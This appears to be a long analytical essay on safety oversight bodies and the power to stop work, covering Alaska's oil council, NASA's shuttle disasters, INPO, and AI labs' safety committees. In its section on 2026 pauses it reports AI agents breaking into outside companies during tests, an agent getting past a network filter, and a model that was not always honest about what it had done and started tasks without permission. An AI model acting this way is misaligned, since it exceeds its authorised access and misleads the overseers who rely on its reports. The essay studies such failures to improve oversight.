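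Congress required a citizens' council for Prince William Sound in the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990, having blamed the Exxon Valdez spill partly on complacency in the industry and among regulators. The council already existed by then, and in February it had signed a contract with Alyeska, the company that runs the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and the oil terminal at Valdez. PWSRCAC's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* explains that many of the council's founders had also campaigned for the relevant parts of the law.

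Alyeska pays for the council, so its independence needs protection:

- The company has no right to "any degree of control over the formation or operation" of the council, as PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska* quotes the agreement.
- Alyeska must fund the council for as long as oil flows through the pipeline. The payments began at $2 million a year and now exceed $4 million.
- Towns, Alaska Native organisations, fishing groups and other local bodies appoint the directors and can replace them. Government agencies sit on the board without votes.
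- The council has a right of access to Alyeska's facilities.

These protections have gaps. Alyeska and the council renegotiate the council's funding every three years. The Coast Guard must also recertify the council, and it asks in a questionnaire how far the council is building "cooperation rather than confrontation" with industry and government (reproduced in PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation*, 2025). A cautious director could take that as a reason to avoid conflict. According to PolicyRisk's *Terminal and tanker oversight and monitoring*, the council can only advise and may not sue except to enforce contracts.

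The council's clearest influence was on tugboats. In April 1990 its representatives visited an oil terminal in Shetland, Scotland, where crews tethered every loaded tanker to a powerful, highly manoeuvrable tractor tug. A study the council then commissioned with the tanker owners and the Coast Guard found in 1994 that Alaska's escort system was inadequate in several ways, especially in bad weather. Fishermen, environmentalists and shipping company presidents sat on the steering committee of a larger risk study, which concluded in 1996 that escorts had reduced the risk more than any other measure but needed improvement. In 1997 the shippers agreed to seek bids for two tractor tugs.

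The council supplied much of the evidence, but the state put pressure on the shippers. Tankers could not operate without a spill plan approved by Alaska's environment department, and in early 1997 the governor and the department insisted on the new tugs in meetings closed to the public. The council asked the department to wait until it had reviewed the request for bids, but the department approved the shippers' plan nine days after receiving it. In the terms of *Responsive Regulation*, the council had good access to information, no seat in the meetings where officials made the deal, and almost no right to sue. Two of the council's directors and one of its member groups, the Cordova fishermen, had formally challenged the state's earlier approval in 1995. Nobody can say how many spills the tugs have prevented, partly because double-hulled tankers were replacing older ships in the same years.

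According to Alaska Public Media's *Report pinpoints concerns over new oil tanker escorts for Prince William Sound* (2017), the council commissioned another report after the purchase, when Alyeska changed its tug operator. That report raised concerns about the design of the replacement vessels.

The council has also helped workers, although no union is a member. Current and former Alyeska employees brought it safety concerns, including some about a 2022 incident in which snow and ice broke vents on oil storage tanks. The council commissioned a report by Billie Garde, a lawyer, who in 2023 documented unacceptable risks at the terminal. Alyeska reviewed its practices and hired an outside auditor. Alaska's two senators asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the agencies that oversee the pipeline, and the office published its report in June 2025.

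This account comes from the council's own application for recertification, which gave it a reason to describe its work favourably, so its admissions of failure are easier to believe. After a fire near a storage tank in August 2023, the council asked both Alyeska and the state fire marshal for the investigation report, but it still had not received a copy in November 2025. In 2019 it urged the state to make sure the buried liners around 14 oil tanks would keep a spill out of the groundwater, because inspections had found cracks and holes in the liners. The state has given Alyeska until November 2028 to finish checking them.

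### Local commissions around French nuclear sites

France has built local participation into national law. Officials in Alsace created a commission to monitor the Fessenheim nuclear plant in 1977, the government encouraged others from 1981, and a 2006 law gave these local information commissions a firm legal basis. There are now more than 30. Local politicians hold at least 40% of the seats, and environmental groups, trade unions, and a combined category of experts and business representatives hold at least 10% each.

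A commission can obtain safety documents from the plant's operator and the nuclear regulator, and the operator must tell it about incidents. It can also pay for its own measurements and expert studies. In 1989 the Fessenheim commission had independent scientists follow the plant's ten-year inspection. But no commission can order a repair or shut down a reactor. The national government decided to close Fessenheim, which stopped producing power in 2020.

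A lack of money limits what the commissions can do with their rights. The regulator has given them roughly €1 million a year in total, or about €30,000 each, on top of support from local authorities. By comparison, Alyeska pays more than $4 million a year to one council. The 2006 law provided for some commissions to receive a share of the tax on nuclear sites, but governments long left that provision unused. Many of the politicians on the commissions represent towns that depend on the local plant for jobs and tax revenue, which may make them reluctant to criticise it. Every major French nuclear site has a commission, so researchers cannot compare major sites with and without one to see whether commissions make plants safer.

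### Do workers' representatives prevent injuries?

Researchers have better data on workplaces, because they can compare thousands of employers that have safety committees with thousands that don't. In 1995 Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl analysed a survey of 432 British manufacturing plants. Plants where unions appointed all the employee members of a joint safety committee had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 workers than plants where managers alone decided safety arrangements. The survey covered a single point in time, so the difference may have arisen because well-run companies were more willing to set up committees.

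Paul Fenn and Simon Ashby found nearly the opposite in 2004, using a later survey of about 2,000 British workplaces. Workplaces with safety committees and more union members reported more injuries. Workers in dangerous workplaces may be more likely to unionise, and unionised workers may be less afraid to report an injury.

Deaths and severe injuries are much harder to hide. Alison Morantz compared unionised and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Depending on the statistical model, unionised mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide because they are rare. Mining unions also do much more than take part in committees, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to participation.

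Pennsylvania gives employers a 5% discount on injury insurance if they set up a certified committee of workers and managers. Hangsheng Liu and colleagues matched participating firms with similar non-participants and reported in 2010 that injuries fell no faster at the participants. But injuries fell more at participants that followed the programme's rules well than at those that followed them poorly.

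None of these studies assigned committees at random. Together they suggest that union-backed representatives probably prevent serious injuries, and that a committee set up to get a discount does little unless the firm takes it seriously. They provide less evidence about catastrophes, which can happen even where ordinary injuries are declining. The record on ordinary injuries at BP's Texas City refinery was improving before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005.

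### Who is absent from the oversight of AI

When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, he said it would coordinate the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, KUNR reported. The list does not include workers, unions or patients. All four leaders are from the government, so the listed groups can expect at most to be consulted. The only other parties to the White House accord were companies.

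Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, criticises both the closed meetings and a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a safety body that AI companies would fund. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The poll is a good reason to want independent standards, but it is little evidence of who should sit on the body that writes them.

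Several organisations have tried to bring the public in:

| Attempt | Who took part | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 members of the public, during the week of the first AI safety summit | Make recommendations |
| Citizens' panel on AI, Belgium, 2024 | 60 randomly selected residents | Make recommendations on EU policy |
| Meta's community forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Discuss how chatbots should behave and answer a survey before and afterwards |
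| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Propose and vote on principles for an experimental model |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–25 | Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and civil society groups | Comment on drafts written by independent experts |

The participants in Anthropic's experiment came closest to changing a product. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles and trained a small model on them. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles, and did about as well in tests of language and mathematics. But Anthropic framed the question, decided which statements to leave out and could ignore the result. Participants could not delay a model's release in any of the five attempts.

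Critics call such exercises decorative. Sherry Arnstein, an American official who had worked on federal housing programmes, made the classic version of this argument in 1969. She ranked participation on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and classed consultation as tokenism because nothing obliges officials to act on what they hear. In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues applied the argument to machine learning and warned of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a product look legitimate.

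Supporters of participation can reply that this is an argument for giving people specific powers. Anyone can check whether a group may see test results, whether it has money that the company cannot withdraw, and whether officials must answer its questions in writing by a fixed date. The council in Alaska has guaranteed money, but if officials had also faced a deadline for answers, it might not have waited more than two years for a fire report.

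These powers are harder to arrange for AI. Some test results could help someone build a weapon, so perhaps only a few representatives with security clearance could read them. AI also doesn't meet the condition that the issue be local, because the people at risk from a frontier model may live anywhere. Narrower groups would be easier to form. Nurses and patients, given paid time and a technical adviser, could oversee a model used in hospitals. Unions could negotiate over models used at work, much as pilots' unions take part in aviation safety teams. For broad value questions, such as how much risk to accept for faster medical research, a randomly selected panel seems fairer than a contest between organised groups.

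Even a well-funded group needs an authority that can act on its findings. Alaska's environment department could refuse to approve the tankers' plans, and the shippers agreed to seek the tugs. An American citizens' council for AI could publish a damning report on a model, but no federal agency yet has clear legal power to refuse that model a licence.

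## Safety units inside companies and the power to stop work

No American agency licenses AI models, so the companies that build them decide whether to release them. Companies in high-hazard industries often give part of the responsibility for similar decisions to a safety unit, a team or committee that reviews the work of the people building or running the product. A safety unit has authority if it can delay or stop work without first persuading the people in charge of it.

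Authority is easy to confuse with other things a safety unit may have. Suppose a safety team learns on Friday that a model due out on Monday sometimes deletes users' files:

- The team has influence if the product manager usually takes its advice. Influence often shrinks as a deadline approaches.
- The team's reporting line determines who hears the warning. If it reports to the chief executive, it can quickly reach someone able to postpone the release, who may still refuse.
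- The team has responsibility if the company will blame it for the deleted files. It can have responsibility without any power to postpone the release.

The power to stop work achieves little if the safety unit never hears of a danger or has become reluctant to act. This makes it hard to decide where to put the unit. Safety staff outside a project learn of problems late, and engineers may ignore them. Staff inside the project find out earlier, but they depend on its budget and gradually adopt its aims.

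To catch a serious problem, a safety unit must learn of it and then stop the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside unit learns of 30% of serious problems and stops the work in 90% of those cases. It catches 27% of serious problems. An inside unit that learns of 90% but stops the work in only 30% of those cases also catches 27%. Reformers try to raise both rates for this reason, for example by placing safety specialists in a project while another department pays and promotes them.

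In 1990, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described this dilemma at NASA. An outside safety panel depended on NASA for its information, while NASA's own safety staff depended on money and people from the programmes they checked.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal it.

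The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's booster managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and overruled their engineers. Nobody had invited a safety specialist to the discussion, and the senior officials in charge of the launch never heard about it.

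Many people concluded that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that they had mostly followed the rules, and that their idea of an acceptable risk had shifted over several years:

1. After a flight, engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, such as an O-ring eroded by hot gas.
2. They analysed it and found a reason to tolerate it, for instance that a second ring would still seal the joint.
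3. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.
4. When it returned safely, engineers compared any new damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design.

Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She also described how information got lost between units. Each office knew its own part of the shuttle, and each level of review passed a shorter summary to the next, so doubts tended to disappear on the way up.

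The records already contained a strong warning about cold weather. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found O-ring damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033,

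or about one in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because it tests a pattern that investigators chose after the accident. But it would have justified a delay. The engineers argued mainly from the flights with damage, one of which had taken place in warm weather, so the evidence looked inconclusive. A safety analyst with the full flight records might have noticed the pattern.

Vaughan's account can make the managers seem too innocent, since engineers objected and managers overruled them. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, was harsher. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer, cites his complaint that NASA altered its safety criteria to keep flights on schedule. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, and engineers at one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

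The two explanations suggest different remedies. If managers gamble, giving someone else the power to stop a launch may be enough. But if standards drift, that person's may drift too, unless they have their own data and the right to decide what counts as normal.

### Columbia

In 1986 the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created an office within weeks, but its head lacked that authority and safety staff still depended on the programmes for money, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

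The Columbia board, chaired by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, investigated NASA's second shuttle loss. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch. On 1 February the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem, much as they had once accepted damaged O-rings.

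Engineers asked for images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. They relied partly on a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the piece that had struck the wing. Safety staff attended the important meetings but said little.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced this silence to how NASA organised and funded safety. Each programme bought safety services from NASA's field centres, so safety specialists depended on the programme they were meant to check. The shuttle programme's manager was responsible for shuttle safety but had a safety staff of one. Another official held four safety roles across three levels of the agency and had to independently assess his own activities. NASA had told the board that any employee could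 stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. In practice, to stop one, staff would have had to challenge managers who had more information and controlled their funding.

### The technical authority and its later history

The Columbia board proposed an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant waivers (permissions to depart from a standard). NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as the journalist Graham Warwick reported.

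In 2002, a task force had suggested a simpler reform in which a safety office would hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, alongside NASA and its main contractor. The board thought this imperfect. A last-minute veto is hard to use, because refusing a launch when the crew is ready takes courage and strong evidence. A technical authority controls the standards, so it can object years earlier, when a change costs less, and can prevent a programme from reclassifying damage as normal.

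The board's main model was Naval Reactors, which oversees the US Navy's nuclear propulsion. Its director serves for at least eight years, and its technical experts control safety requirements separately from the managers who watch costs. The navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. By the rule of three, this puts the accident rate below about one in 1,800 reactor-years, at 95% confidence. We cannot tell from this record how much of the success came from the organisation and how much from conservative designs and intensive training.

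Gehman wanted a permanent process because he expected schedule pressure to return within 18 months. He told a congressional hearing that NASA should not have to rely on top managers to step in when it did, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

NASA's first version was close to the board's proposal. The agency chose respected engineers as "technical warrant holders", each in charge of the standards for one system or technical field. Headquarters funded their work, and they had as much authority as programme managers on questions of human safety. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving this authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. Some of it went to engineers who worked on the projects and to a chief engineer for each project. These engineers knew the hardware well, but they were also more likely to share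 the project's aims.

NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three authorities, for engineering, safety and health, and says they implement the board's recommendation. They do so only partly, because the board wanted a separate body with its own budget. But NASA extended the idea to all its space flight programmes, and the authorities report through a different chain of command from programme managers.

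In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Several thrusters failed during the approach, and the crew briefly could not fully control the capsule. NASA had paid Boeing and SpaceX to develop separate capsules so that it would have a spare, which gave its managers a strong reason to want Starliner to succeed. NASA's investigators found that the programme's culture "prioritized provider success over technical rigor", SpaceQ reported. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, published their report in February 2026 and said advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Isaacman has flown twice with SpaceX, Boeing's competitor, but the investigators finished before he took office.

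The technical authorities therefore did not prevent a poorly understood spacecraft from carrying a crew. NASA later decided that Starliner was not safe enough to bring the astronauts home, and the capsule returned empty. But NASA made that decision after an obvious failure, when stopping is much easier to justify.

### Safety groups at nuclear plants and Boeing

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission, proposed that each company running a nuclear plant have a separate safety group to regularly evaluate its procedures and operations and report to high-level management. The proposal did not explicitly give the group power to stop a reactor. The commission also insisted that the whole organisation was responsible for safety. Operators might otherwise assume that the safety group would notice their mistakes.

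In 1980 the NRC made the idea a requirement for companies seeking new operating licences. Each plant needed at least five full-time safety engineers who worked on site but reported to a senior official outside the chain of command for power production. This is a sensible answer to the dilemma because the engineers could see daily operations while reporting to someone without production targets, although they could only recommend changes.

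Boeing's experience shows that separate management can still leave safety staff open to retaliation. The 2020 law that followed the 737 MAX crashes required an expert panel to examine the company's safety culture and its employees who act for the FAA. The panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews and a review of over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety. Many employees did not understand Boeing's safety programme, and some doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of the employees who act for the FAA, which reduced opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

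The panel also concluded that years of reorganisation and downsizing had weakened the influence of human-factors specialists and pilots on cockpit design. Boeing still employed these specialists, just as the NRC had kept a few after 1985. Interviews and surveys are good evidence of whether employees dare to speak, since an employee who expects retaliation may keep quiet even if the fear is unfounded. They cannot show how many design decisions changed because the specialists and pilots had less influence.

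### Who can stop an AI model

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest known power to stop a release. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee that September and that it gained the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

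The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The other members in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. According to the foundation, Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. None of the five is known mainly for work on human factors or system safety.

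Kolter would not tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he later testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had delayed releases. This campaign group has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, so it had little reason to exaggerate the committee's independence, but it describes the evidence of oversight as limited.

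The committee depends on staff below it to discover problems. Under the safety framework that OpenAI published in 2025, an internal advisory group reviews test results and makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing who now runs the tests and who manages the testers. Placing the testers in product teams would give them earlier information but expose them to the pressures that silenced NASA's safety staff.

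Anthropic divides the job between a Responsible Scaling Officer and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks and, under the 2025 version, approved important training and release decisions together with the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of Anthropic, took the post in 2024 while also serving as its chief science officer. This gave him excellent access to information, but it also meant he was checking research he helped to lead. His conflict was a milder form of the one the Columbia board found in the official with four roles.

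Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They have included the head of a global health charity and the head of a think tank on national security. They can appoint a majority of the company's directors, but they have no published power to stop a particular model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company also dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The officer therefore has less of a fixed rule to rely on when opposing a release.

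Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and products, and an AGI Safety Council, which considers risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Two executives chaired the first when Google described it, and Shane Legg, a computer scientist who co-founded the laboratory, led the second. Under Google's 2025 safety framework, a company governance body must find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level of capability. This gives the body formal power to block such a release, but Google has not published a full list of members or a case in which either council stopped a release.

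The White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September, calls for each company to have an "independent committee of the board of directors". According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee would oversee the people running the controls, receive reports from them and from internal and external auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It does not define "independent", name any profession or give the committee power over a release, so a company could comply by appointing directors without safety expertise who read a report every quarter.

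| Body | Known members and professions | Who appoints them | What it can stop | Known case of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Two AI researchers, a technology executive, a retired general and a lawyer | OpenAI Foundation's board | A model release | Delays, according to Kolter's testimony |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | One officer; a physicist took the post in 2024 | The company | Training and releases, jointly with the chief executive under the 2025 policy | None publicly attributed to the officer |
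| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees from fields such as global health and national security | Existing trustees | Nothing directly; it appoints directors | None |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Executives and researchers; no full list | Apparently the company | Release of the most capable models, under the 2025 framework | None published |
| The Accord's board committees | Directors; no required professions | Each company's board | No stated power | None; first meetings due by 31 January 2027 |

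### The pauses and the shelved release of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic discovered that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. It reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

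In September OpenAI went further and paused training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models wherever they had access to software tools. Accounts of the reason differ. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The incidents in both accounts are evidence that the company's controls had failed, which is a good reason to stop, but neither account states who ordered the pause or whether anyone opposed it.

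The clearest decision came on 28 September, when OpenAI announced, one day before its annual developer conference, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised limits and on describing its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

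In an interview reported in reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, Jain said the model scored worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether it did what people wanted. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also started tasks without permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe, but it was less likely to give up on a difficult task.

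This decision compares well with NASA's before the Columbia accident. OpenAI acted on test results before releasing the model, and measured it against both the previous version and a required standard. Standards could still drift if OpenAI released a slightly worse model and then used it as the next baseline, which would repeat the process that Vaughan described. A fixed standard would prevent this, but OpenAI has not published the scores or the minimum that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to reach.

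Jain explained the decision, but it is also unclear from the public statements whether her team could have blocked the release alone, whether Altman made the choice or whether Kolter's committee voted. The decision would have been a harder test if other executives had wanted to go ahead. OpenAI had introduced two other models the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, so holding this one back may have been a fairly small sacrifice.

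Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's safety committee, wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could make that easier by publishing a short record each time it stops work or overrules a decision to stop, covering who decided, which test results they used, who disagreed and what must change before work resumes. The company could remove details that would help an attacker and still name the person or committee with the final say.

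## Oversight by other companies in the same industry

Under peer oversight, companies in the same industry examine each other's safety work and put pressure on those that fall behind. If OpenAI published the test scores that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, engineers at Anthropic or Google could probably interpret them fully, but few other outsiders could.

A trade association promotes its members' interests, largely by lobbying, and has little reason to criticise a company that pays its fees. A self-regulatory organisation also gets its money from the industry, but it sets rules for its members and enforces them. It may work under a public supervisor that can overturn its decisions, or it may answer only to its members. American nuclear companies use separate organisations for lobbying and oversight. The Nuclear Energy Institute lobbies for them in Washington, and the Institute of Nuclear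 Power Operations (INPO), in Atlanta, evaluates their plants.

### How INPO works

The Kemeny Commission said in October 1979 that the nuclear industry should set and police its own standards of excellence. Executives were already planning a body to do this, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in December, less than nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

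INPO puts pressure on a weak plant in several stages:

1. About every two years, a team spends roughly two weeks at the plant, watching people work and comparing what they do with INPO's standards. Some members are INPO staff, and others are on loan from other plants.
2. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 4.
3. INPO shows the ratings to the chief executives of all the companies at a private meeting. An executive with a poor rating has to face the others.
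4. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for plants with good ratings.

The public sees neither the ratings nor the reports. NRC staff can read the reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold INPO documents from a campaign group that had asked for them. INPO argues that people speak more openly to visitors who will not publish what they hear. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is strict.

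In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees, a political scientist with unusual access to INPO's staff and documents, described how this pressure worked. One of his main cases is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO had criticised the plant for years and complained to senior managers, who promised improvements but changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept and played video games in the control room.

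The company then wrote a recovery plan that focused on the plant's own staff. INPO's president, Zack Pate, thought this was inadequate because he believed the trouble began with the company's top managers. In January 1988 he told the company so in a scathing letter, which soon became public. Within months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had retired early. The plant did not restart until 1989.

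INPO had diagnosed the problem correctly, but its private criticism had little effect until the NRC closed the plant. INPO could then make a judgement about the company's leaders that the NRC would have found hard to enforce, because its rules mostly concerned equipment and procedures.

### Rees's argument

Rees explained INPO's influence with an argument that has four premises:

1. An accident at one plant harms every company in the industry.
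2. The companies know this, so each wants the weakest plant to improve.
3. People from other plants can recognise a weak plant.
4. Someone can punish a company that ignores its peers.

If all four hold, a body run by the companies will push weak plants to improve, even though the companies pay for it.

A shared danger does not by itself make companies check each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 50 companies, and that evaluating one plant costs $1 million and reduces the chance of an accident there by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost each of the other 49 companies $200 million, so the evaluation is worth 0.001 × $200 million = $200,000 to each of them. None of them would pay for it alone, but together they gain $9.8 million, so it makes sense for them to share the $1 million cost.

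When companies compete, a company is a hostage only if it loses more from a rival's accident than it gains from customers who leave that rival. In 1979 most American nuclear companies had a legal monopoly in the areas where they sold electricity, so they stood to gain almost no customers from another company's accident.

The first premise is well supported for nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, every reactor owner had to pay for new equipment and training. Germany permanently closed eight reactors soon after the Fukushima accident, although their owners had nothing to do with it. American law also requires owners to share the cost of a very large accident, and the most they can owe is more than $150 million per reactor.

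The second premise depended on an accident. Even before 1979, an accident at one American nuclear company could have harmed the others, but the warnings from the Davis-Besse plant in 1977 never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Executives who did not live through an accident may take the danger less seriously.

### What INPO missed at Davis-Besse

The third premise failed at the same Ohio plant. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a football in its steel lid. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was left to hold in the water at full pressure.

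There had been signs for years. Acid deposits covered part of the lid, and rust particles clogged some air filters so fast that staff had to change them every few days. INPO's evaluators had visited regularly without finding the hole. The NRC's resident inspectors at the plant also missed it, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection of the nozzles by several weeks.

Many engineers in the industry believed that boric acid would dry on a hot lid and do little damage, and an evaluator from another plant was likely to share that belief. Peers are good at noticing when a plant falls below the industry's usual standard, but they may overlook a mistake that the whole industry is making. INPO afterwards asked every American plant to examine its own safety culture, which was a useful response to the managers' failure to follow up the warning signs. INPO would have needed corrosion specialists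 from outside the industry to correct the mistaken belief about the acid.

### Peers without a way to punish

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which companies founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident, tried to extend peer review to every country. It began reviewing plants in 1992 but did not require members to accept reviews until 2006. Every commercial plant had received at least one by 2010, so a plant could have waited well over a decade for its first review. WANO also had no equivalent of INPO's link between ratings and insurance, and the national regulators backing it varied in strength.

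TEPCO, which owned Fukushima Daiichi, was a member of WANO. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, far above its defences. But WANO's reviewers concentrated on how people ran plants and largely left design to others. After the accident in 2011, the members agreed to more frequent reviews that would also cover emergency preparations and some aspects of design. The members had shared the same danger before the accident, but WANO had no remit to examine the sea defences and no power to make TEPCO raise them.

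Oil companies copied INPO less closely. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The government halted deepwater drilling for months, which hurt companies that had no part in the accident. A presidential commission recommended an industry safety institute modelled on INPO. It warned against putting the institute inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for the industry and had opposed stricter safety rules. The American Petroleum Institute nevertheless set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011.

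The centre accredits outside auditors and publishes safety figures for its members as a group, but it does not confront their chief executives with a ranking. Insurance gives it little help, since the largest oil companies can cover many of their own losses, as BP did. Oil companies also compete for drilling rights and guard their technology, so letting in each other's engineers puts more at risk for them than it did for the nuclear companies. Major spills are too rare to show how much the centre's location has mattered, but an organisation that lobbies against a rule is badly placed to tell its members that they need it.

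The chemical industry provides a better test, because some companies stayed outside its programme. American chemical makers started Responsible Care in 1988, partly in response to the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside checks and no serious penalty for breaking its code. In 2013, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that membership substantially reduced accidents. Both results may be right, because an accident draws attention to the whole industry, whereas few people notice slightly higher emissions from one plant, so members had a stronger shared interest in preventing accidents.

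### Did INPO make plants safer?

American nuclear plants improved after 1979. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year, and by 2000 they produced 88%. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Each shutdown makes equipment and operators cope with a sudden change, so the decline is some evidence of greater safety.

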